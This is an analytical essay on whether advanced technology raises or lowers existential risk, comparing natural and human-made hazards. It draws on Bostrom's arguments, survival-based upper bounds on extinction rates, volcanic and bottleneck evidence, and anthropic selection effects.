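# Does advanced technology raise or lower existential risk? The evidence on natural and human-made hazards

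## The claim that civilisation creates the greatest risks to its own survival

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and naturally arising diseases have always threatened people. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that are new or still to come. Researchers compare the two groups partly to decide which dangers to work on, and partly to help judge whether technological progress makes humanity safer.

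The notion of existential risk dates from *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the heading "Weighing up the evidence", Bostrom wrote that the greatest existential risks over the next couple of centuries appear to come from the activities of advanced technological civilisations. He based this on direct considerations, meaning the study of particular dangers and how each could cause a catastrophe, and left open whether more general facts about the world add any support. He also refused to blame technology, because without it humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

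The claims that technology creates the worst dangers and that humanity has no hope without it seem contradictory. Whether they are depends on what one counts and over what period.

### How Bostrom reached the claim

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that wipe out Earth's intelligent life. In a "crunch", people live on but can never develop much further. A "shriek" is an advanced future that achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things worth valuing.

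He ranked the bangs roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical self-copying machines the size of bacteria) first and nuclear war second, with badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered pathogen also in the top five. Natural disease was ninth of eleven, and an asteroid or comet impact was tenth. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity.

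The conclusion follows from the list because human activity produces the top risks in each of the four groups. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions, among them asteroid impacts, hostile aliens and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. But the ranking was his own judgement, which he offered as a basis for discussion, and much of it concerned technologies that did not exist in 2002. The "direct considerations" are a survey of scenarios, and the conclusion depends on how sound that survey is. His overall figure also rests on his judgement. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion and gave no time period.

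Bostrom also considered a more general argument. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they seem unlikely to wipe it out in the next century or two, but there is no similar record for the products of advanced civilisation. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't depend on studying any particular hazard, and Bostrom chose not to rely on it. No one could be living on a planet that a natural disaster had sterilised, so survivors would see a long record of survival even if such disasters were common on planets like Earth. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Bostrom thought that correcting for it required a method that did not yet exist.

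In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) began instead with the survival argument that humanity has come through natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, so none of them seems likely to end it within the next hundred. He then supported this with scientific models of impacts, eruptions and gamma-ray bursts. In an endnote, he acknowledged that the selection effect, which had left the question open in 2002, weakens the argument somewhat. He concluded that human activity accounts for "the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future", mostly through technological breakthroughs that have not happened yet, but granted that no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities to these risks.

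Both versions are weakest in how they treat dangers with no track record, since a danger that humanity has never faced could turn out to be harmless. Bostrom replies that "risk" here means probability given what people currently know. In his example, a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether it does. By the same standard, he counts the first atomic explosion as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure then.

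That is a sensible way to make decisions, but it means that some of the estimated risk from human-made hazards reflects ignorance. Better knowledge could lower or raise the estimate without any change in the world. Estimates for natural hazards with long records have less room to change in this way.

### What counts as existential, natural and human-made

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition in the later paper refers to *premature* extinction and to potential for *desirable* development. An existential catastrophe occurs when such an outcome happens.

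The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe. Second, some outcomes that people survive seem about as bad. Her examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on.

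The wider definition is harder to apply. As Greaves observes, somebody living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. Humanity's long survival also tells us much less about the risk of a lasting dictatorship than about the risk of extinction, so an estimate of one risk cannot be used for the other.

A human-made hazard, which the literature calls "anthropogenic", is a danger that human activity creates, while a natural hazard has some other origin. The *Definition* of a hazard that is standard at the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) adds a third category, "socionatural", for dangers such as climate change that combine natural and human factors, and it excludes armed conflict from the anthropogenic category. Existential-risk researchers include war. This difference matters a good deal because nuclear war is second on Bostrom's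 list.

Disease can be hard to classify as natural or human-made. Bostrom leaves naturally occurring disease off his list of exceptions, although people don't create natural viruses, and he doesn't explain why. He may have been thinking of his own remark that travel, the food trade and city life may have made a global pandemic more likely than ever before. If so, he confused the source of a danger with the conditions that let it do harm, and disaster research has separate terms for these.

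### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes disaster risk as the combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is the dangerous process itself, exposure is the presence of people and property where it strikes, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show how exposure and vulnerability affect the number of deaths. In January, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 200,000 people. In September, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Christchurch, New Zealand, killed nobody. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake* (2010) attributes this partly to luck, since the earthquake struck at 4.35 on a Saturday morning, when exposure was low and masonry fell into empty streets. It attributes the rest to low vulnerability, because New Zealand had construction standards based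 on decades of earthquake engineering. In Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, about 70% of buildings collapsed, according to UNDRR's *Building codes saves lives*.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of construction. The NZ Herald pointed out that the ground also moved significantly less in Christchurch, because the fault was further away. Better evidence comes from within Christchurch, where one earthquake hit buildings of different ages. *The contrasting fortunes of Christchurch and Port-au-Prince* describes modern timber-framed houses that flexed and stayed upright, while older buildings downtown took the worst damage. In February 2011 another earthquake struck the city, this time in the middle of a working day, and the death count reached nearly 100 on the first day alone.

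"Natural" describes only the origin of a hazard. The death toll from a natural hazard depends heavily on what people have built and where they are, and technology can change both for better or worse.

### Rates, totals and ceilings

Estimates of existential risk come in different units. Some researchers give a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far. Others give the risk over a whole century. If the yearly rate is *h* and stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the risk over the period is whatever remains:

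risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in its calculations. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the chance of extinction is about 9.5%, the figure Bostrom gives. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 would give 10%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

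Real rates need not stay constant. Suppose the danger were 1% a year for ten years and then vanished. The risk over the century would be 9.6%, almost the same as with a steady 0.1% a year, because both cases have the same cumulative risk (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) of 0.1. Over a thousand years, however, the steady rate builds up to a 63% chance of extinction, while the risk from the ten-year danger stays at 9.6%. Anyone who asks whether a course of action is "safer" therefore has to say over what period.

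Comparisons between natural and human-made risk often set an upper bound on natural risk against a best guess for human-made risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. The true figure could be one in a million and the bound would still be correct. For most human-made hazards, the record of survival is decades long at best, which is too short to give a useful upper bound, so people rely on estimates.

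### Three questions in one

People often ask whether technology is a net source of existential risk. They may be asking where most of the risk lies now, whether technology has so far raised or lowered the total, or how more technology would change it.

Two hypothetical planets each have a civilisation like ours. Large asteroids often hit the first, and before its people had any technology they faced a 10% risk of extinction per century. The second is rarely hit, and its people started with a risk of 0.1% per century. Both civilisations then learned to deflect asteroids and built terrible weapons.

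| Risk of extinction per century | Natural, before technology | Natural, now | Human-made, now | Total, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombarded planet | 10% | 1% | 4% | about 5% |
| Quiet planet | 0.1% | 0.05% | 4% | about 4% |

Most of the present risk on both planets is human-made, but technology has halved the total risk on the bombarded planet and multiplied it by about forty on the quiet one. The dominance of human-made hazards today therefore doesn't show whether technology has raised or lowered the total risk. We also need to know how dangerous nature was to begin with, and the bound from human survival suggests that Earth is more like the quiet planet.

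We can't tell from either planet's history whether the next invention will raise or lower its risk. Technology had raised the quiet planet's total risk, but a defence that halved the danger from weapons would cut it to about 2%. A new weapon that doubled that danger would raise the bombarded planet's total to about 9%, close to its original level.

Bostrom's claim about the greatest risks concerns only where the danger lies now. In the same paper, he writes that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century apart from asteroid and comet impacts, so by his account technology has raised the total risk so far. He is more guarded about the future, and recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This recommendation would make little sense if all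 technologies raised the risk or all lowered it.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash once the fuel ran out, so its best course is to burn fuel faster for a while to escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity likewise needs far more technology in the end, along with more insight and better coordination. But he warns that the shortest path may not be the best one, because some discoveries could be fatal if they came before people could control them.

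Bostrom's claim that humanity would have no chance without technology follows from his definition of existential catastrophe. A humanity that never developed technological civilisation would have lost most of its potential, so he counts that failure as one, a type of crunch he calls "technological arrest". He can therefore hold both that technology may raise the risk in a given century and that it is the only way to avoid an otherwise certain loss. A reader who cares only about extinction need not accept the second view on those grounds, and would instead want evidence of natural hazards that would eventually kill everyone and that only technology can stop.

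## What human survival and the geological record show about natural hazards

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Under Bostrom's argument from human survival, this puts a numerical upper bound on the combined risk from all natural hazards, including any that nobody has thought of.

### From survival to an upper bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues begin by assuming that the risk of extinction is the same every year. If μ is the yearly rate, the chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is

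e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. This is the earlier survival formula, (1 − *h*)ⁿ, with time running continuously instead of in yearly steps.

If μ, the annual probability of extinction from natural hazards, were one in 10,000, the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. Humans have lasted that long, so either our ancestors were extremely lucky or the true rate is lower. If μ were one in a million, the chance would be 82%, and our survival would be unsurprising.

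To find a bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues work backwards. They decide how much luck is too much to believe in, then find the rate at which survival would have needed that much. If they draw the line at a one-in-ten chance, the equation is

e^(−μt) = 0.1, so μ = ln(10)/*t* ≈ 2.3/*t*

If humans have existed for 200,000 years, a constant risk of natural extinction above about one in 87,000 a year would have given them less than a 10% chance of surviving this long. For that chance to fall below one in a million, the risk would have to exceed roughly one in 14,000 a year.

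The result also depends on the starting date. Modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a find from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may have more primitive features. One can also count from the split with the Neanderthals or from the origin of our genus, *Homo*.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly bound, one-in-ten luck | Yearly bound, one-in-a-million luck |
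|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of one in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7% over a century, one in 87,000 to about 0.11%, and one in 870,000 to about 0.01%. Ord, who co-wrote the paper, gave similar figures in an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* (2015), where he put the risk from all natural causes below 1% a century and probably below 0.1%.

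The one-in-ten figure is the chance that humans would have lasted this long if the rate were exactly one in 87,000. This is different from a 10% chance that the true rate is above one in 87,000. Calculating that probability would also require a prior view of which rates are plausible.

The record sets no lower limit either, because long survival is most likely of all if the risk is zero.

### Which risks the bound covers

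The calculation assumes a constant rate, but if the risk rose and fell over the past 200,000 years, the result is still a bound on its average. Applying that bound to the present century requires assuming that natural risk is no higher now than it was on average.

It is reasonable to assume that natural hazards themselves have stayed about the same over human history. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, criticises the survival argument at length but accepts that this is probably true, since it would be an odd coincidence if hazards had intensified just as civilisation appeared. His main objection is that civilisation has changed our vulnerability, and so how much harm these hazards can do.

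Baum also points out that civilisation in any form has existed for only about 10,000 years, so the earlier 190,000 years are little evidence of how easily a natural disaster could destroy it. The same formula applied to 10,000 years, again assuming a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, gives an upper bound of one in 4,300 a year, or about 2.3% a century. This is twenty times the bound on extinction, and it assumes that the first farming villages and today's global economy are equally vulnerable.

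The two-million-year bound is the tightest, but it is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, and several *Homo* species died out during that time. The record is therefore evidence about how often the whole lineage might end, and is compatible with individual species dying out fairly often. The bounds based on 200,000 and 315,000 years are safer for estimating the risk to *Homo sapiens*.

### Other species and mass extinctions

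Because of the selection effect that worried Bostrom, it helps to have evidence that doesn't come from our own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look first at mammals. The highest fossil estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, so a typical species has about a one in 560,000 chance of dying out in any year. Other fossil studies suggest lower rates, and all the estimates are well below one in 87,000.

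The highest mammal extinction rate is above the tightest human bound of one in 870,000, but the two are compatible because a species with the mammal rate would still have about a 3% chance of lasting two million years. Humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which gives them some advantages over the typical mammal, but their large bodies and long generations are sometimes linked to a higher risk of extinction.

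Estimates based on our closest extinct relatives are similar. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median survival time for hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If extinction risk is constant over time, those medians correspond to an annual risk of between one in 1.4 million and one in 900,000.

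I would base a best guess about natural risk on these lifespans rather than on the survival bound, which only gives a ceiling. They suggest a risk of about one in a million a year, or 0.01% a century. Even that may be too high for us, because some of those species probably died out through competition with our own ancestors, and none of them had billions of members on every continent.

Mass extinctions, in which many unrelated groups of species disappear within a geologically short time, are much rarer. Five major ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, or about one every 108 million years. Including 13 lesser ones makes it about one every 30 million years. Even if all 18 would have killed all humans, the yearly risk from such events would be about 2,000 times lower than the loosest bound.

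### How often the known hazards strike

The last check is to examine each hazard separately. The table gives the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. A flood basalt is an outpouring of lava far larger than any eruption in human history. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which space itself would change to a lower-energy state, and the change would destroy everything in its path.

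| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 years (an older estimate was 1.1 million) |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years |
| Supernova | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |
| Vacuum collapse | more than 1 billion years |

If each of the last five events were certain to kill everyone, their combined extinction risk would be about one in 4.7 million a year, or 0.002% a century. That is a fifth of even the tightest survival bound, and it must be an overestimate, since many 5 km asteroids would probably leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once in 15 million years.

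The hazards in the table therefore seem to pose much less risk than the survival bound allows. But the table has no entry for natural disease, for which there is no comparable estimate of how often an outbreak could threaten the species, and it can't include hazards that nobody has discovered. The survival bound is looser, but it covers both disease and undiscovered hazards.

### Why large eruptions do not break the bound

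If eruptions of this size occur every 17,000 years, as in the first row of the table, and humanity's yearly risk of extinction is below one in 87,000, the eruptions are at least five times too frequent for each one to cause extinction.

*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that eruptions of magnitude 8 and above, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, occur on average once every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The study covered explosive eruptions of magnitude 4.5 and above. Earlier counts were too low because the traces of old eruptions wear away or go unnoticed, and because some databases rounded magnitudes down. The estimate allows for both problems.

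This frequency, one in 17,000, is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest bound of one in 14,000, although they mistakenly write that it exceeds that bound. It does exceed all their tighter bounds, but it would exceed the loosest only towards the shorter end of Rougier and colleagues' range.

More importantly, the two numbers measure different things. One is the chance that an eruption happens, and the other is the chance that humanity dies out. To get from the first to the second, one has to multiply by the chance that an eruption of that size kills everyone:

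yearly risk of extinction from eruptions = yearly frequency × chance that each one causes extinction

If such eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about twelve of them in 200,000 years. For the extinction risk to stay below one in 87,000 a year, each eruption can have had at most about a 20% chance of wiping us out. Counting from the origin of *Homo* lowers the limit to 2%.

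The more often these eruptions happen, the less deadly each one must be. If the true interval is 5,200 years, the 20% limit drops to 6%. Rougier and colleagues concluded that volcanoes threaten civilisation more than people had thought. They may well be right, but their result doesn't raise the upper limit on the risk of extinction.

Ice cores provide similar evidence from smaller eruptions. Large eruptions put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and some of it falls as sulphate on the polar ice. *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) reports 678 of these deposits in an Antarctic core that correspond to eruptions of about magnitude 6.5 or more, including 75 of about magnitude 7 or more. There was one of these larger eruptions every 2,700 years, about five times as often as the loosest bound would permit if they all caused human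 extinction. The rate varied over the 200,000 years but showed no trend, which also supports the assumption that this hazard has not grown.

The same reasoning applies to asteroids. If one at least a kilometre across hits Earth every 500,000 years, members of our genus have probably lived through about four impacts.

### What happened after Toba

The eruption of Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago is the best test of how deadly a very large eruption can be. Rougier and colleagues list it at magnitude 9.1, so it threw out about twelve times as much material as the smallest magnitude 8 eruption. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that Toba had caused a "volcanic winter" and nearly driven humans extinct. If so, humanity might have survived by luck.

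Most later evidence points the other way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological work showing that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. They add that most great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash then, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people also lived in northern India, much closer to the volcano, before and after it erupted.

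These findings did not rule out a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery, because most climate records from the period blur decades together. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) have now filled much of that gap in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*. They studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, which builds up in yearly pairs of layers. A light layer forms in the cool dry season, when the water mixes deeply and algae called diatoms bloom, and a dark layer forms during the rest of the year. They found Toba's ash, 0.3 mm thick, in one of the dark layers and could then trace the following years almost season by season.

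The first dry season after the eruption left a thick, light-colored layer in the lake's sediment, a sign of cooler weather and deeper mixing. The rains that followed were weak. By the third year the lake had returned to its usual pattern, and Park and colleagues conclude that the acute effects lasted less than two years. Similar thick layers formed in later decades without any eruption.

Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the whole lake and left a different kind of sediment, which is absent. The chemical signal from Toba was only about a quarter of the range the researchers measured across 450 years. From this evidence, they infer that the eruption cooled the area by less than 1°C, and their best maximum estimate is about 0.5°C.

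That last step assumes that the chemical signal grows roughly in proportion to the cooling, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure. One African lake also can't show what happened in Asia. Park and colleagues make an exception for places buried under thick ash, such as parts of India, and the eruption took place in the northern winter, when it would have cooled the northern continents more. But a disaster has to reach everyone to cause extinction, so if people in eastern Africa had two slightly cool, dry years, the species was in no danger.

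Some evidence points the other way. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in human occupation of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests Toba as one possible cause of a local extinction. But the gap seems to begin about 6,000 years before the eruption, and a generally hostile climate would also explain it.

Genetic studies don't show a single worldwide crash either. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* used whole genomes to estimate past population sizes, and found declines between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The Khoisan of southern Africa fell only to 74% of their earlier peak, the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, and the ancestors of Europeans and Asians to 8 or 9%. Small groups leaving Africa and founding new populations would produce that pattern, but a global volcanic winter would not obviously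 do so.

Toba's size seems to have been a poor guide to its effect on the climate, which depends heavily on how much sulphur an eruption puts into the upper atmosphere. Estimates of Toba's sulphur range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, and those from ice cores are near the low end, at around 200 million. Size also seems to be a poor guide for Los Chocoyos, another huge eruption, in Guatemala. *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption* uses ash from Greenland and Antarctica to date it to 79,500 years ago, and disputes the idea that it changed the climate for thousands of years.

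### Did our ancestors nearly die out 900,000 years ago?

A much older event would be more worrying, if it really happened. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. A "bottleneck" is a sharp fall in population followed by a recovery.

Hu and colleagues reached this figure using DNA from 3,154 living people, without any ancient DNA. Genetic variants build up over generations, and some are now rare while others are common. The team counted how many variants occur at each frequency, then used a new program, FitCoal, to search for the history of population sizes that would best explain the counts.

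Very different histories can produce almost identical counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) showed this in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*. They constructed a history with a mild decline and no severe bottleneck that would produce nearly the same counts as the history Hu and colleagues had inferred. Then they simulated genomes from it and gave the results to three programs. Two of them recovered something close to the true history, but FitCoal reported a sharp bottleneck that was not in the simulated history.

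Deng and colleagues also objected that the original study found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. The two groups had the same ancestors until they separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in both.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that the proposed history fitted the data better with the bottleneck left out.

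The original team, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (2026), using ten billion simulations to check FitCoal against mushi, a program that both sets of critics had used. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the simulated counts in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was far less accurate. When the team simulated a population that had gone through a bottleneck, FitCoal detected the bottleneck but mushi did not. The team also now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

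This answers part of the criticism. If mushi misses real bottlenecks, its failure to find this one is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. But Deng and colleagues had found that FitCoal also reports bottlenecks that aren't there, and a test on data that contain a bottleneck can't check for that.

Fossils haven't settled whether the population crash happened. The original team points to a gap in the African fossil record at about the time of the proposed crash. The anthropologist Chris Stringer replies, in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, that he would expect a gap everywhere if the change in climate had been severe everywhere, but other parts of the world have fossils from that period. The geneticist Aylwyn Scally doubts that modern DNA can answer the question at all. He told Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go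 Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, that genetic differences between living people are "very uninformative" about anything earlier than about 200,000 years ago.

Even a real bottleneck would not necessarily mean that humans came close to extinction. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found that the genetic data fit better if modern humans descend from two populations rather than one. These populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The one that contributed more of our ancestry went through a sharp bottleneck just after the separation, perhaps because a small group had moved away and founded it. The other was much bigger at the time, so a crash in the first would have left plenty of human ancestors alive in the second.

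I think the evidence is against the bottleneck of 900,000 years ago, though researchers are still debating it. If it did happen, the survival bounds would still hold, because they depend only on our ancestors having survived. But it would be a reason to think that the true risk was closer to the upper bound than to zero. Even so, one near-extinction in two million years is a rate of one in two million per year, which is below the tightest bound even if such events are normally fatal. A population of 1,280 that survived for 117,000 years would also be evidence that small groups of humans are hard to wipe out.

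### The same method applied to the years since 1945

Nothing in the formula e^(−μt) is specific to natural hazards, so it works equally well for the dangers that arrived with nuclear weapons. The first atomic explosion was in 1945, 81 years ago. At one-in-ten luck the bound is

μ = 2.3/81 ≈ 0.028

The record therefore rules out only average extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be 94%.

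This bound is so loose that it rules out very little. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving the past 81 years at various rates, and the risk over a hundred years at each rate.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 81 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The risks in the bottom two rows differ by a factor of about a hundred, but people would probably have survived the past 81 years under either, so their survival gives almost no reason to favor one estimate over the other. If the risk were 1% per century, people would still have a one-in-ten chance of surviving alongside these weapons for about 23,000 years, so it would take that long to rule out even this risk at the one-in-ten level.

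Counting from 1945 also overstates the period in which nuclear war might have killed everyone, because the few bombs that existed then could not have done so. That period is even shorter for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so the bound is weaker for them.

A loose bound means that the record is too short to rule out a high risk. It isn't evidence that the risk is high, because the calculation uses only the number of years and would give the same 2.8% for any other invention of 1945, however harmless. People who think human-made hazards are dangerous and people who think they are safe both need evidence other than our survival so far.

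Baum describes a comparison that is open to this objection. When something has never failed in *n* periods, one rule of thumb from engineering estimates the chance of failure in each period as

P = 1/(3*n*)

With 200,000 years of human survival, the formula gives about two in a million a year for natural hazards. With the 77 years between 1945 and Baum's paper, it gives about four in 1,000 for human-made ones, which is three orders of magnitude higher. Baum writes that several studies rely significantly on this kind of reasoning when they rate natural risks as much lower than human-made ones.

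But the two estimates differ only because the records differ in length. Dividing 200,000 by 77 gives about 2,600, which is also the ratio between the estimates. By the same rule, a technology that appeared last year would have a one in three chance of ending humanity this year, and its risk would fall to one in 30 after a decade even if nobody made it safer.

An engineer who has to estimate the chance that a part will fail, when it has never failed before, may reasonably start with this rule and correct the estimate as evidence comes in. But using the rule to compare natural and technological risk only restates that technology is new. Baum doesn't endorse the comparison, but he objects to the estimate for natural risk, which he thinks may be higher than two in a million. The estimate for human-made risk seems weaker to me.

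If natural hazards carry a risk of at most about 0.1% a century, as the survival record suggests, human-made hazards need only exceed that to be the greater danger. Bostrom's claim that most of the risk is human-made could therefore be true even if that risk were quite small in absolute terms. It would be false only if human-made hazards were extremely unlikely to destroy us, and we can't determine whether they are from 81 years of survival.

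Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that judging human-made risk "relies far more on speculation", but they offer a rough calculation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been about one in 3,000, using Kennedy's lower figure. That is more than four times the loosest bound on natural risk and more than 250 times the tightest.

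The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. At one in 10,000, the risk in 1962 would be one in 30,000, which is lower than the two loosest bounds on natural risk but still higher than the others. The calculation also compares one exceptionally dangerous year with an average over 200,000 ordinary ones. A fair comparison would require estimates of how often the world comes that close to nuclear war and how likely such a war is to kill everyone.

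## Whether the survival record is biased because we are here to read it

The upper bounds based on human survival could be much too low if Bostrom's worry about selection effects is right, because people on a planet that had escaped disaster by luck would also find that life there had a long history. Bostrom asked what else they should expect to see, and whether they should expect to be more primitive than we are. He thought the answer depended on which observers we should count ourselves among, and he left the question open.

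### The anthropic shadow

The worry acquired numbers in a paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), *Anthropic Shadow*. They consider a single disaster, such as an eruption the size of Toba. P is the chance that it happens during some period of the past, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. Since humans are here, either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humans survived it, which has probability PQ. The chance that survivors have an eruption in their past is therefore

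PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In the paper's example, the chance of an eruption over a million years (P) is 0.5, and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. Out of a thousand planets with people on them, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took that 9% as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

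This factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. It is about 50 when Q is 0.01, and when Q is zero, no survivor ever finds the disaster in the record, whatever its true frequency. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. Their term "anthropic shadow" refers to disasters so severe and so recent that nobody could be around to find the traces.

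A plot of known impact craters by size and age may illustrate this bias. There are almost no very large young craters, and the only clear outlier is the Chicxulub crater from 65 million years ago. But giant impacts are rare anyway, so a gap in the recent record is weak evidence of an anthropic shadow.

Turchin argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) that if the shadow is real, it also makes human activity more dangerous. A sterilising catastrophe might be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action could then set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. But he thinks that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens Earth's habitable future by only a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave millions of years.

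### A bound from the date of Earth's formation

One response is to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, did this for cosmic events that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. They began with objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. If such destruction were common, we would see its results elsewhere, unless whatever destroyed those objects would have destroyed Earth too.

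Vacuum collapse gets around this test. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy anything else before it arrived. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum collapse often destroyed regions of space, few places would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Let τ be the average time before a collapse reaches a given place, and *f*(*t*) the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t*. The share of observers whose planet formed at time *t* is then proportional to

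*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/τ)

The calculation doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, because that time affects early and late planets alike. This is a great advantage, since nobody knows how long evolution usually takes. Given an existing estimate of *f*, the chance of Earth forming so late would be below 5% if τ were under 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ were under 1.1 billion years.

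The physicist Adrian Kent found an error in the original argument. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), he points out that the formula assumes a danger that acts both before and after the planet forms. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If the risk starts only at formation, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer anything about the risk from when Earth formed.

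Kent is right about asteroids and most of the other hazards on the original list, but vacuum collapse could act before the planet formed, by destroying the region where it would have formed. The extended version of the paper credits him with spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only for vacuum collapse.

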